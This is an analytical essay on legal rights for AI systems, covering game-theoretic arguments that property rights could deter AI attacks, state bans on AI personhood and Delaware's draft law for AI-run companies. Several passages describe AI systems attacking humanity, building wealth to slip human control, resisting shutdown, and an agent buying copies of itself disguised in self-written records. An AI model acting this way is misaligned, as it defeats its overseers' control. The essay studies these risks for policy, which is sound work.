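Humans could promise AI systems property rights, wait until the systems were rich, and then repeal the law granting those rights. A legislature usually keeps the power, in Hohfeld's sense, to repeal its own statutes, so the systems could still lose their wealth. A system that expected repeal would have a reason to attack first, as in the original game.

Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would not want to repeal the law, because they would lose the vaccines and other benefits of trade. This is a good answer if humanity decides as a single player. But a developer that wanted all of its system's earnings could lobby for repeal while everyone else bore the risk of war. Salib made the related point to Filan that leaders sometimes start wars that benefit themselves but harm their countries.

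Repeal looks easier in Salib and Goldstein's discussion of the danger of granting rights too early, where they predict that humans would override those rights after a failed AI takeover. That reassures humans, but it gives AI systems less reason to rely on the rights, because a system that behaved well might lose them after another system's attack. The law could reduce this risk by letting courts punish only the systems responsible, if humans could identify them.

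Developers might also avoid building AI systems that could keep their own earnings. Filan suggested that the proposal could work like a pause on AI development, because developers would struggle to profit from training such systems. Salib answered that a system could owe its developer perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had received 100 times their money. This would give investors a reason to build it but also make each trade less valuable to the system, weakening its reason to keep the peace.

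### The case that any grant leads to loss of control

Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting AI systems almost any rights would lead, step by step, to human disempowerment. The op-ed *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025) warns that AI systems could "quietly accumulate legal rights" to property and contracts until they became a dominant economic force. On this view, AI systems gaining power through the law is a greater danger than a sudden escape from human control.

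Salib and Goldstein's own proposal follows part of this path. They start with contract rights, add property rights so that AI systems can keep what they earn, and then add tort claims to protect that property. They also say that AI systems would need due process to enforce these rights. Salib told Filan that a system could not bargain freely if its developer could direct all of its time or turn it off. The sequence is hard to stop because each step is reasonable once the previous one is in place.

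Courts could extend the sequence further. Ehrett points out that law develops by analogy, and thinks arguments for AI personhood could build on the rights of business corporations. The history of corporations supports both sides, because American courts gradually gave them many, but not all, of the constitutional protections that people have. Corporations are an imperfect precedent, though, because humans normally own them and receive their profits.

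Salib and Goldstein try to set limits in advance by denying AI systems any right to improve themselves, to reproduce or to have comprehensive privacy. Whether those limits would last depends on politics as well as the reasoning behind them, because rich AI systems could pay for campaigns to remove them, perhaps through companies that already have speech rights.

The two sides also worry partly about different outcomes. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for a future in which humans lose much of their relative wealth and authority without major violence. Such a future would count as a success in Salib and Goldstein's game, since neither side attacks. For Hoel and Aguirre, humans would still have lost control, so evidence that trade prevents war does not address their objection.

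Chesterman rejects AI personhood on the more practical ground that software can already do business without it. He thinks that most legal systems could grant AI systems personhood, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Instead, he would require traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and money set aside to pay for possible harm.

This argument is persuasive for an AI agent whose only goal is to do its principal's work. It does not answer Salib and Goldstein, who are concerned about systems with goals of their own. Under present law, such a system can negotiate contracts for its company but gets nothing for itself, so the contracts give it no reason to avoid conflict. Chesterman's proposals could still help if better oversight let humans find and stop these systems before they became dangerous.

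### Payments held in trust

Humans could instead pay AI systems without giving them control of the money. Suppose a company transfers $10,000 to a human trustee for every month that its AI system works honestly. The trustee must spend the money on the system's goals, within agreed limits. If the system's goal is to find prime numbers, the trustee could fund mathematicians or rent computers for the search, but could not buy weapons or run unsupervised copies of the system.

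| Legal position | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Title to the money | Trustee |
| Powers to spend, invest and make contracts | Trustee |
| Immunity against the company taking the money back | Trustee, if the company cannot revoke the trust |
| Claim that the trustee use the money as promised | AI system, if the law recognises it as a beneficiary |
| Power to sue a dishonest trustee | A human whom the company appoints |

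Under this arrangement, the AI system has neither title to the money nor any power over it. At most, it has a claim to have the money spent as promised, which a human must enforce. This is almost the reverse of the Roman *peculium*, property that a slave could manage but had no legal claim to.

It might not require AI personhood either. American states already let people leave money in trust for a pet, which cannot own property, and let a human go to court if the trustee misuses the money. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI systems.

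A trust could also reduce a system's reason to resist being turned off. If the trustee would keep paying for the search for primes after the shutdown, the system's goal could still advance. This would not help if the system's goal were to keep running or to get something no trustee would buy.

The main difficulty is again whether the AI system can trust humans. It could not sue on its own, so the trustee and the human enforcer might agree to keep the money. An independent trustee with a public record of keeping such promises would be more convincing than one employed by the developer. Trust payments are safer for humans than ownership, but the limits on spending make them less valuable to the system. A strong AI system would therefore have less reason to cooperate, and the payments may not outweigh what it could hope to gain from an attack.

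### Before or after AI systems could win a conflict

The disagreement depends largely on whether AI systems would receive these capacities before or after they could win a conflict with humanity. Salib told Filan that the systems in the model "can't be too weak" or too strong. Humans can turn off a weak system. A system that could win with almost no losses, and had no use for human trade, would gain nothing from keeping the peace. Rights make the most difference between these extremes, where both sides have reason to fear a war.

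Salib and Goldstein would grant rights before AI systems reach that middle range, and would rather act too early than too late. By granting rights early, humans would give up the chance to force weak systems to work for nothing. AI systems could therefore take the grant as a sincere sign that humans meant to cooperate.

Opponents of AI rights have most reason to fear granting them early, while systems are weak, because a weak system could use wealth to become strong. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system needing only more resources to threaten humanity is not really weak, since it could try to get them by persuading people or copying itself. This makes it true almost by definition that rights for weak systems are safe, but it does little to help a legislature decide whether a particular system is weak. Salib and Goldstein also overlook that a system unable to steal $1 billion without being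 stopped might earn that much lawfully over ten years.

Delaying rights is also risky, because AI systems that became strong while they had no lawful way to pursue their goals could be in the prisoner's dilemma before humans noticed. Salib and Goldstein think that conflict would then be practically certain, so rights could at worst postpone it. This conclusion follows from the payoffs they assume. If humans could reliably detect and shut down dangerous systems, or agree not to build them, conflict would be much less likely and granting rights would be riskier by comparison. Salib and Goldstein accept that a ban on building such systems might be wise if it were feasible, but they see many political and practical barriers to it.

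Salib suggested to Filan that the first AI systems to receive rights might have to accept rules that slowed further AI progress. That could give humans more time before AI systems became able to win a conflict with them. A system would accept such rules only if it preferred secure trade now to the chance of taking everything later, and humans would need a way to check that it was complying.

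## Laws that deny AI personhood, office or property

Since 2022, lawmakers in 12 American states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). No court or legislature has yet granted AI systems personhood. The four laws concern personhood as a whole, while bills in Ohio and Missouri would also bar AI systems from holding company office and owning property, capacities that more directly help an AI agent build wealth.

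### The four laws

Under a 2022 Idaho law, "environmental elements", artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted ...". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes a first draft that covered all animals, including humans, and made no exception for corporations. The bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, replaced it within a week. The final version preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022. It does not define personhood, so it is unclear whether Idaho could let an AI agent own a bank account without recognising it as a person.

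The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in an AI system. The full text, in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), counts courts, the Legislature, local councils and rule-making agencies as governmental entities. In Hohfeld's terms, these entities have a disability, and everyone else has the matching immunity. For example, a Utah judge cannot declare an AI agent a legal person to whom a hosting company in the state owes money.

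Utah's law binds judges and agencies, but the Legislature can repeal it. Its scope is uncertain because Utah defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of any other kind of person, which could mean the whole set or any one of them. Senator Michael Kennedy suggested during the debates that the Legislature could give the Great Salt Lake rights without making it a person. On that reading, Utah could also give an AI agent the right to own property without making it a person. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged the law in January 2025, but Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

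North Dakota's law is weaker than most summaries suggest. The original 2023 bill forbade granting AI systems personhood "or any right personhood entails", which would have covered individual legal capacities, and it would also have denied personhood to corporations. Liebman explains that legislators removed the prohibition and passed only a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. AI Frontiers counts the result as a ban, but Liebman's account is more convincing because it follows the bill through its amendments.

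Tennessee also defined "person" in its state code to exclude artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), which summarises the enacted law. The law firm Orrick reports that the law took effect on 23 April 2026 and also excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". The original draft, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025), keeps corporations and associations as persons.

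A definition of "person" that excludes AI controls what existing statutes mean. If a Tennessee statute lets any "person" register a deed, then under that definition an AI agent has no power to register one. But the definition doesn't bind the Legislature, which could give AI agents that power by naming them in a new statute.

### Bills in other states

None of the other bills had become law by 1 September 2026, when AI Frontiers published its count. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, surveyed several of them in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review). JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) covers the Missouri bills, and *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) covers the Kentucky proposal.

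| State | What the bill would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Deny AI systems personhood, company office, property and liability | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Missouri | Much the same as Ohio's | Two bills left House committees by March 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Deny AI systems personhood | House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Kentucky | Confirm that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Representative Adrielle Camuel announced it in September 2026 |
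| Washington and South Carolina | Copy Utah's definitions and list of excluded entities | Pending in the first half of 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Deny AI systems marriage and all other legal rights | Considered in 2026 |

### One company under each law

Suppose Rosa still owns her $100,000 LLC and leaves its business decisions to an AI agent. The Idaho and Utah laws would not affect her, because the LLC is the legal person and neither law covers who may run a company. AI Frontiers notes that the exclusion laws leave open whether agents that are not persons can run a corporation.

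| | Idaho and Utah laws | Tennessee law | Ohio and Missouri bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the AI agent as manager | Depends on company law | Fails if company law requires a "person" and uses the general definition | Void |
| The LLC's contracts | Stand | Stand | Probably stand |
| The LLC's property | Stays with the LLC | Stays with the LLC | Probably stays with the LLC |

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager, or in a "similar role", in any legal entity. It would also make any such appointment void, so people would lose the legal power to appoint an AI system as well as permission to do so.

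Voiding the appointment would probably not void the company's contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, software can bind the company that uses it without holding any office. A supplier who regretted a sale could argue that nobody with authority had approved it, but Rosa set up the software to make such deals.

Rosa could therefore name herself manager and let the AI agent carry on as before. A creditor might object that the agent was still serving as manager in practice, but the bill sets no penalty for this. The only consequence it states is that an appointment is void, and Rosa would not have appointed the agent.

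The property clause has a similar limit. Under the Ohio bill, the law would not recognise AI systems as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property. But the bill also assigns any assets that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so the drafters seem to have expected AI systems to keep managing other people's money. Rosa therefore probably wouldn't have to take back the company's bank password, despite the word "controlling".

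For Rosa's company, the responsible person is probably the LLC. The clause would matter more if an AI agent had earned $1 million in cryptocurrency after its owner died, because it would give the agent's developer or operator a claim to the coins. They would still have to find the coins and get the key. If the developer and the operator were different companies, they might also have to dispute who gets the money, because the bill does not rank their claims.

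The ban on holding office would matter most if Rosa withdrew and left an LLC without members, as Bayern proposes. A court could treat an operating agreement that gives every decision to software as the appointment of an AI manager and declare the appointment void, leaving nobody with authority to act for the company. But the bill does not require that a human hold office, so Rosa could try forming two LLCs that own and manage each other, with the same software making decisions for both. A court might still treat the software as the real manager, but the bill's wording would not clearly support that.

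### A company formed in another state

Rosa could also form her LLC in a state that allows AI managers and then open an office in Ohio. The Ohio bill covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" but does not mention companies formed in other states. A court could therefore apply the ban, or it could follow the internal-affairs rule and let the other state's law decide. If it followed that rule, Rosa could avoid the ban by paying to register in the other state. Delaware, where drafters have proposed a company form for AI, could become an obvious choice.

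Utah's law would have more effect if another state made an AI agent itself a legal person. Utah's courts could not recognise the agent's personhood, so the agent would struggle to sue a Utah customer in its own name. It could avoid the problem by trading through an ordinary company. The exception in Idaho's law covers only entities that the state recognised before July 2022, so Idaho's courts would find it harder to decide how to treat new kinds of company designed for AI.

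*Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that the Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, hopes enough states will pass such bills to persuade Congress to ban AI personhood nationwide. A federal version of Utah's law would still let Rosa's AI agent run her company. Congress would have to copy the Ohio bill's ban on AI holding office to stop her from choosing a more permissive state.

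### Who pays for harm

The Ohio bill makes an AI system's owner or user responsible for harm the system causes, even through misuse. Developers and manufacturers may also have to pay if a defect caused the harm. The AI system itself cannot be liable, and an owner cannot avoid responsibility by calling it "aligned". *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) adds that an owner who fails to supervise a potentially harmful system could be found negligent.

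The bill defines "owner" as anyone who creates, controls, deploys, operates or has authority over an AI system. Suppose Rosa's agent causes $2 million of harm. The LLC counts as an owner but has only $100,000. The victims could argue that Rosa is an owner too, though she would reply that limited liability protects her.

To pierce the corporate veil, the victims would have to show that someone deliberately underfunded the company to avoid paying damages, that its structure hid or deflected responsibility, or that Rosa directly controlled decisions about the AI system while using layers of companies to shield herself. An owner who left everything to the agent could more easily deny direct control than one who took part. This encourages Rosa to stay out of decisions, but her duty to supervise discourages that. Another clause forbids using corporate protections to evade responsibility for direct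 harm, and courts would have to decide how these rules interact.

Missouri's bill became more lenient in committee. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* originally would have let courts pierce the corporate veil on similar grounds. The committee's replacement, the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, omits this and would shield developers and deployers from punitive damages and criminal liability, even for gross negligence, if they followed state standards based on a federal framework for managing AI risks. Victims could still seek ordinary compensation, but Rosa's company could pay only $100,000 of it.

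The planned Kentucky bill aims to stop people from avoiding criminal responsibility just because they used AI to carry out the crime, according to *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026). That covers someone who tells an AI agent to commit fraud. It would help less if Rosa told her agent to obey the law and it traded on inside information anyway. Katherine Forrest, the former federal judge, told Kaste that there is "a hole in the law" for such cases. Rosa may lack the intent that the crime requires, and a court cannot convict the software.

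### Why legislators want these laws

The blog post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* identifies four main motives for the bills: religion, liability, child safety and opposition to environmentalism. The last dominated the early bills. Nichols told Idaho legislators that the farming industry feared personhood for animals, and warned them about a planned robot brothel in Texas. She acknowledged that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, accused environmentalists of using personhood "as a weapon". In North Dakota, Cole Christensen accused groups such as the World Economic Forum of wanting to "phase out Congress", according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*.

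Later sponsors have talked more about AI itself. In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), sponsors pointed to AI chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and suicides among teenagers attached to AI companions. But their law does not expressly stop a company from putting an AI agent in charge, and redefining "person" is unlikely to make teenagers less attached to chatbots.

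Claggett bases his bill partly on the belief that only humans are made in God's image. He also wants to stop people and companies from shifting blame to AI, and told Kaste, "It is the human responsible before the court." Oklahoma's sponsor gave a similar reason. None of the four motives is to prevent AI systems from growing rich, which may explain why the laws restrict legal status broadly but do little to restrict the handling of money.

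### Are the bans premature or incoherent?

An AI Frontiers essay argues that the bans are premature. Legal status might make very capable AI agents easier to hold accountable, since they would have money to lose, and a ban passed now may be hard to undo. The essay concedes that an AI system could use property, contracts and companies to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. It favors narrower rules, such as barring AI from bank accounts or the stock market.

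Rost objects that the laws treat today's chatbots and all future systems alike and have no expiry date. He proposes that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review. His claim that they close the question "permanently" is too strong, since Utah passed its law in about ten weeks and could repeal it as quickly. An expiry date would also help rich opponents of a ban, such as an AI-run company, because they would only have to block its renewal instead of persuading a majority to repeal it.

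Rost also fears that officials will treat the question of AI consciousness as settled. He compares the bills to a 1996 law that barred a federal health agency from promoting gun control. The law did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison is loose, as Rost partly admits, because the AI bills do not restrict research funding.

Critics call these laws incoherent because corporations remain legal persons. Brooks explained his bill by saying that a person is a human being, yet Utah still treats companies as persons. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, argues that legislators in Idaho and Utah use human genetics as the test for personhood, which fits their laws protecting embryos but cannot explain why corporations are persons. Liebman concludes that the statutes reflect political values more than any consistent theory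 of personhood.

This is a good criticism of the sponsors' reasoning but a weaker one of the laws. A legislature can consistently recognise companies because they help people pool money, and refuse to recognise AI systems because it expects that doing so would cause more harm than benefit. Kalantry also opposes personhood for current AI systems, because victims might have to sue software with no assets while its developers escape liability.

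That is the best argument for a ban, but it supports rules about liability more directly than rules about personhood. Kalantry describes a California law that stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The law keeps companies answerable without settling the future legal status of AI systems. A ban on personhood does not ensure that a company can pay its victims.

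### How much the laws would slow accumulation

None of these laws limits how much money an AI agent can manage. In Idaho, Utah or Tennessee, Rosa's company could grow as fast as before, and the Ohio and Missouri bills would hardly slow it. If Rosa hired a human manager for $500 a year to satisfy the bills, the fee would be 0.5% of the company's money in the first year and a smaller share as it grew. A manager who could be sued would have some reason to watch the agent, but one who held thousands of posts, as some professional directors do, could not watch it properly.

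The laws would do more to keep AI agents from owning wealth themselves. They would have little immediate effect, because no AI agent owns anything yet. But Utah's law would stop judges from accepting the analogy with corporations that Ehrett expects advocates of AI personhood to use, which protects Rosa's power to take the company's money away from her agent. Tennessee's definition offers less protection, because it governs only how courts read the state's code. Neither law helps if Rosa never uses her power, or if she gives it up by leaving the company without an owner.

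The Ohio and Missouri bills could make ownerless companies harder to run, at least if they were formed in those states. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) goes further and proposes requiring natural persons to control AI systems. Such a rule could stop Rosa from using two LLCs that manage each other, because a human would have to be in charge somewhere. Its effect would depend on what counted as control. A human who had to know what the company owned, and could dismiss the AI agent and withdraw the money, would be a much stronger check than one who only signed the annual filing.

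## Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI

Other states have passed laws against AI personhood, but Delaware officials have drafted a bill that would let AI agents run a new kind of company. The draft of 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which has a single owner (its member) and an AI agent as its manager. AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which the state supervises a business closely and exempts it from some rules.

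A state committee studied the idea for about a year, and John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a Wilmington corporate lawyer, was the main drafter, according to Spotlight Delaware. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to keep a stable value. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative, so work had begun before Cuban's post.

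Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, Quinn reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Legislators are likely to take it up in 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

### The case for a visible company

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the main public argument for the draft law in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay co-wrote the 2023 *Science* essay on putting AI agents inside a legal form, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. They argue that AI agents can already run businesses, that a ban would fail, and that giving such a business a recognised legal identity would give the people it harms a defendant with money to sue. If no American state does this, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous networks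 beyond the reach of any court.

Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee, told a June meeting that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to its trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when such transactions went wrong. He overstated the problem, because under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act an AI agent's orders can bind the person or company that uses it. Accountability is missing when nobody can identify the user. But an AIC needs a member that applies, gives its name and puts up capital, so an operator who wanted to hide would have little reason to form one. The case for AICs is stronger for honest businesses that might otherwise register somewhere with laxer rules.

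Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees on companies registered there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of state revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of company would bring in more. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so 20,000 of them would add about 1% to the $2 billion.

### Who could do what

Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes the proposal as giving an AI agent its own legal entity. The agent would run the company but would not own it or anything in it.

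| Holder | Main powers | Main limits and duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Manage the business (§ 81-301) and decide to pay profits to the member (§ 81-406) | Must follow the operating agreement, which it cannot enforce, and record every action |
| AIC | Own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, all within its stated purpose (§ 81-204) | Owes its own debts, and needs its member to start a lawsuit (§ 81-702) |
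| Member | Choose and retrain the AI agent, take profits, sue for the AIC and dissolve it (§ 81-601) | Must keep the AIC funded and owes it loyalty and care |
| State | Admit or refuse applicants, suspend them, order an AIC to dissolve (§ 8009) and repeal the law | Cannot exempt anyone from criminal or consumer protection law |

Rosa could not join the sandbox herself, because applicants must be Delaware entities and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Her LLC would have to apply and become the AIC's member.

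The draft would make the AI agent a legal agent of the AIC, a status that software lacks under the standard definition of agency. It also counts the AI agent as a "person" where that word refers to the manager. In Hohfeld's terms, the AI agent would have the power to bind the AIC to a contract but no claim to the proceeds.

The AI agent can pay out profits only to the member, and the member can order a payment even if the AI agent would rather reinvest. The AI agent could still spend the AIC's money on more copies of itself if it could pass this off as a business expense. It would have to record the purchase, but would write that record itself.

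Section 81-204 of the draft gives the AIC the capacity to sue, but under section 81-702 only the member may start or continue a suit to enforce the company's rights. This contradicts Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz, who told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits. If 1,000 customers each owed the AIC $300, its AI agent could write the court papers but would need the member's approval to file them. The agent could probably defend the company without approval, since section 81-702 covers only suits that enforce the AIC's rights.

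The rule in the draft is safer than the one its supporters describe. It would stop an AI agent from using the company to sue the agent's developer against the member's wishes. The agent also could not use the member's duty of loyalty to block a withdrawal of profits, because only the member could sue on the company's behalf. But a member could still approve thousands of weak lawsuits to collect settlements.

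### Powers the member might sign away

Some of the member's powers may be only defaults that the operating agreement can remove. The agreement governs the member's rights, except for a list of matters it cannot change. The list protects the member's right to sue and the court's power to dissolve the AIC, but not the member's power to dissolve it or take out profits. Read literally, the draft would let Rosa's LLC sign an agreement that removed both of those powers and required the AI agent's consent to any amendment. The AI agent could then reinvest everything the AIC earned, and Rosa could not easily reverse her decision.

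The member's power to retrain the AI agent looks more secure, because it comes from a subsection that the agreement cannot override. But the agreement must summarise the AI agent's abilities and training, so retraining that changes these substantially could require amending it. Inside the sandbox, the applicant must swear that it can terminate the AI agent. If officials asked to see the agreement, they could refuse an applicant whose agreement undermined that promise. Legislators could fix the problem by adding the powers to dissolve the company and withdraw profits to the protected list.

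### Limits on growth

Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent law if the tests go well. Several of the strictest limits are part of the sandbox rules, so they would then lapse unless legislators reenacted them.

| Limit | What it hinders | Part of the permanent company form? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one member, and dissolution if there is none | Companies that nobody owns | Yes |
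| No AIC as the member of another AIC | Two AICs that own each other | Yes |
| No banking | Building a fortune on other people's deposits | Yes |
| Minimum capital, held in cash or similar assets | Splitting a fortune among nearly empty companies | Yes |
| Committee approval, with a separate application for each business idea | Forming AICs in bulk | No |
| Tests of at most 24 months | Decades of compound growth | No |
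| Tests only with other entities | Selling to individual consumers | No |

The first two rules block the simplest versions of Bayern's methods. If Rosa's LLC closed and left an AIC without a member, the AIC would have to pay its debts and close too, even if its operating agreement provided otherwise.

The last rule in the table may be a drafting accident. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. So a shop like the one Luna runs could not sell a candle to a passer-by. But the draft also requires AICs to explain how to make consumer protection complaints, so its drafters may have expected some individual customers.

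The time limit would restrict how much an AIC could accumulate. At a 20% annual return, $100,000 becomes only $144,000 in two years. Many AICs would have less time than that, because the whole sandbox lasts 30 months and a company approved after the first six months could not complete a full 24-month test. But when an AIC closed and had paid its debts, its remaining money would go to its member. Rosa's LLC could then put the same AI agent in charge of the $144,000, with no sandbox rules.

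The draft gives no figure for the minimum capital, which the secretary of state would set. If the minimum were $50,000, an AI agent that split $1 million among ten AICs would have to keep half of it in cash or short-term securities. It could not spend that half on computers or pledge a bank deposit that counted towards the minimum. A fixed minimum does much less to limit borrowing, because an AIC may owe any amount as long as its assets exceed its debts by more than the minimum. The draft also requires enough capital for the company's line of business, without defining how much is enough.

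### An LLC between two AICs

The draft bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but it allows an ordinary Delaware LLC to be the member, and no clause stops an AIC from owning that LLC. Rosa's AIC could therefore form an LLC, which could apply to become the member of a second AIC. This seems to comply with the draft if owning the LLC serves the first AIC's stated purpose.

The chain could become a loop if the second AIC formed LLC B and Rosa's LLC transferred its membership of the first AIC to LLC B. Each AIC would then have exactly one member, and neither would be a direct member of the other, but no human would own any part of the group. This structure is Bayern's pair of LLCs with an extra company in each link.

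The sandbox committee could catch this, but only if it asked who owns the applicant. The application form must cover the applicant's key personnel and their legal history, a human contact, the test plan, the shutdown plan and proof of capital. It does not have to cover ownership, although the committee may ask for more information. The later transfer to LLC B would also break the original applicant's sworn promise to serve as the member, and officials could suspend the AIC for it. Outside the sandbox there would be no such promise, and the AIC's public certificate would name only its immediate member.

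An AIC could also own ordinary LLCs without making them AICs. These subsidiaries would need no minimum capital, so the AI agent could use them for risky activities without exposing the AIC's main assets. During the sandbox, officials could object if this went beyond the approved application. To prevent this, a permanent law would need to count indirect owners and apply the capital rule to subsidiaries.

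### How much the committee would check

The committee would have ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, and would need six votes to act. The governor and the secretary of state would appoint six of the ten and could remove those six at any time. The secretary of state would chair the committee and would run the programme day to day unless she delegated that work.

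Her office would have ten business days to review an application, and the committee would have to decide within 30 days of the filing unless it extended the deadline. That leaves little time to test how a new AI agent behaves. The committee would mainly judge whether the applicant understands its own system and has an adequate plan to monitor and stop it.

Applicants could also ask for exemptions from almost any state regulation or licensing rule, but the agency in charge of a rule could veto an exemption from it. Callahan and another committee member told Spotlight Delaware that they could not predict which rules applicants would want to avoid. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" but added that he did not think a company would really do that. The draft excludes only banking, so the committee would be Delaware's main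 safeguard against such a proposal, though federal nuclear rules would still apply.

Once an AIC was running, the secretary of state could immediately suspend its member from the programme and order the AIC to dissolve. She would need reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or conduct harmful to the state or its residents. The member could appeal to the committee, but the draft allows no further appeal. The legislature also reserves the right to change the rules for existing AICs, which would make it harder for them to argue that they had a permanent right to their status.

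### What the member would have to pay

Under section 81-303, an AIC's debts are its own. The section also protects the member from claims that the AIC was merely its instrument or legal agent, if the AIC had enough capital when the harmful act occurred. The member loses this protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which also includes conduct the member should have known was of a prohibited kind. The member is also liable if it allows business that it knows or should know is outside the AIC's stated purpose. Victims can still sue the member for its own carelessness, for example in training the AI agent.

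Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended. The draft gives reason for doubt because it requires a member to keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceed its liabilities plus the minimum capital, and it lets creditors enforce this duty.

Suppose the minimum is $100,000, the AIC has $150,000, and its AI agent causes $2 million of harm. The AIC would need more than $2.1 million to meet the test again, so its member would have to add about $1.95 million. But section 81-303 protects the member from having to pay the AIC's debts "by way of contribution". If courts gave priority to the duty to add money, the member would have almost no protection, but if they gave priority to section 81-303, the victims would share the AIC's $150,000.

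Even the first reading might not help the victims if Rosa's LLC were the member. The LLC would owe the $1.95 million, but its own limited liability would normally protect Rosa. The committee would check the LLC's finances when it applied, but the LLC could have much less money by the time of the accident.

Other critics think the shield is too strong. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called it too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

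Zeberkiewicz answers that the AIC is like any limited liability company. That fairly answers the charge that the shield is unusual, but it weakens the case for a new entity. Rosa's ordinary LLC already shields her, and it has no minimum capital, official inspections or deadline. An AIC would add legal recognition for its AI manager, an explicit defence against agency claims and possible exemptions from state rules. The exemptions may attract applicants more than the shield does.

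The draft permits but does not require insurance, which could pay some victims. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls the AIC an entirely new challenge for insurers that cover directors and officers, because such policies normally cover claims about the decisions of human managers, and an AIC would have no human managers.

### What the AI agent knew and intended

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. Under Section 81-103, a court would presume that both the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent has stored or could derive from its abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its own acts and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen.

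In *Quoine*, the Singapore judges had to ask what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software. Suppose an AIC's AI agent sold ether for 250 times the market rate, as B2C2's program did. If the agent could have worked out that the buyer had made a mistake, a Delaware court would presume that the AIC knew about it.

That presumption could be very broad, because a capable model can derive an enormous number of facts when prompted. An AIC might be presumed to know about an error in a supplier's spreadsheet even if its AI agent had never checked the spreadsheet. The draft does not specify what evidence would overcome the presumption. An ordinary LLC with an AI agent faces no such rule, which gives cautious owners another reason to avoid the AIC.

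The presumptions also don't extend to the member. They would help a victim win a fraud claim against the AIC, but to reach the LLC's money, the victim would still have to prove that Rosa's LLC used the AIC for fraud. Forrest describes a "hole in the law" in which an AI agent told to obey the law trades on inside information anyway. The presumptions would partly fill that hole, but a federal court applying federal securities law would not have to follow Delaware's presumption.

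### Comer's letter and Norm Ai's interest

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer about the draft. TechSpot reports that he asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI programmes. Comer fears that AICs would let owners and investors escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by their AI systems. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

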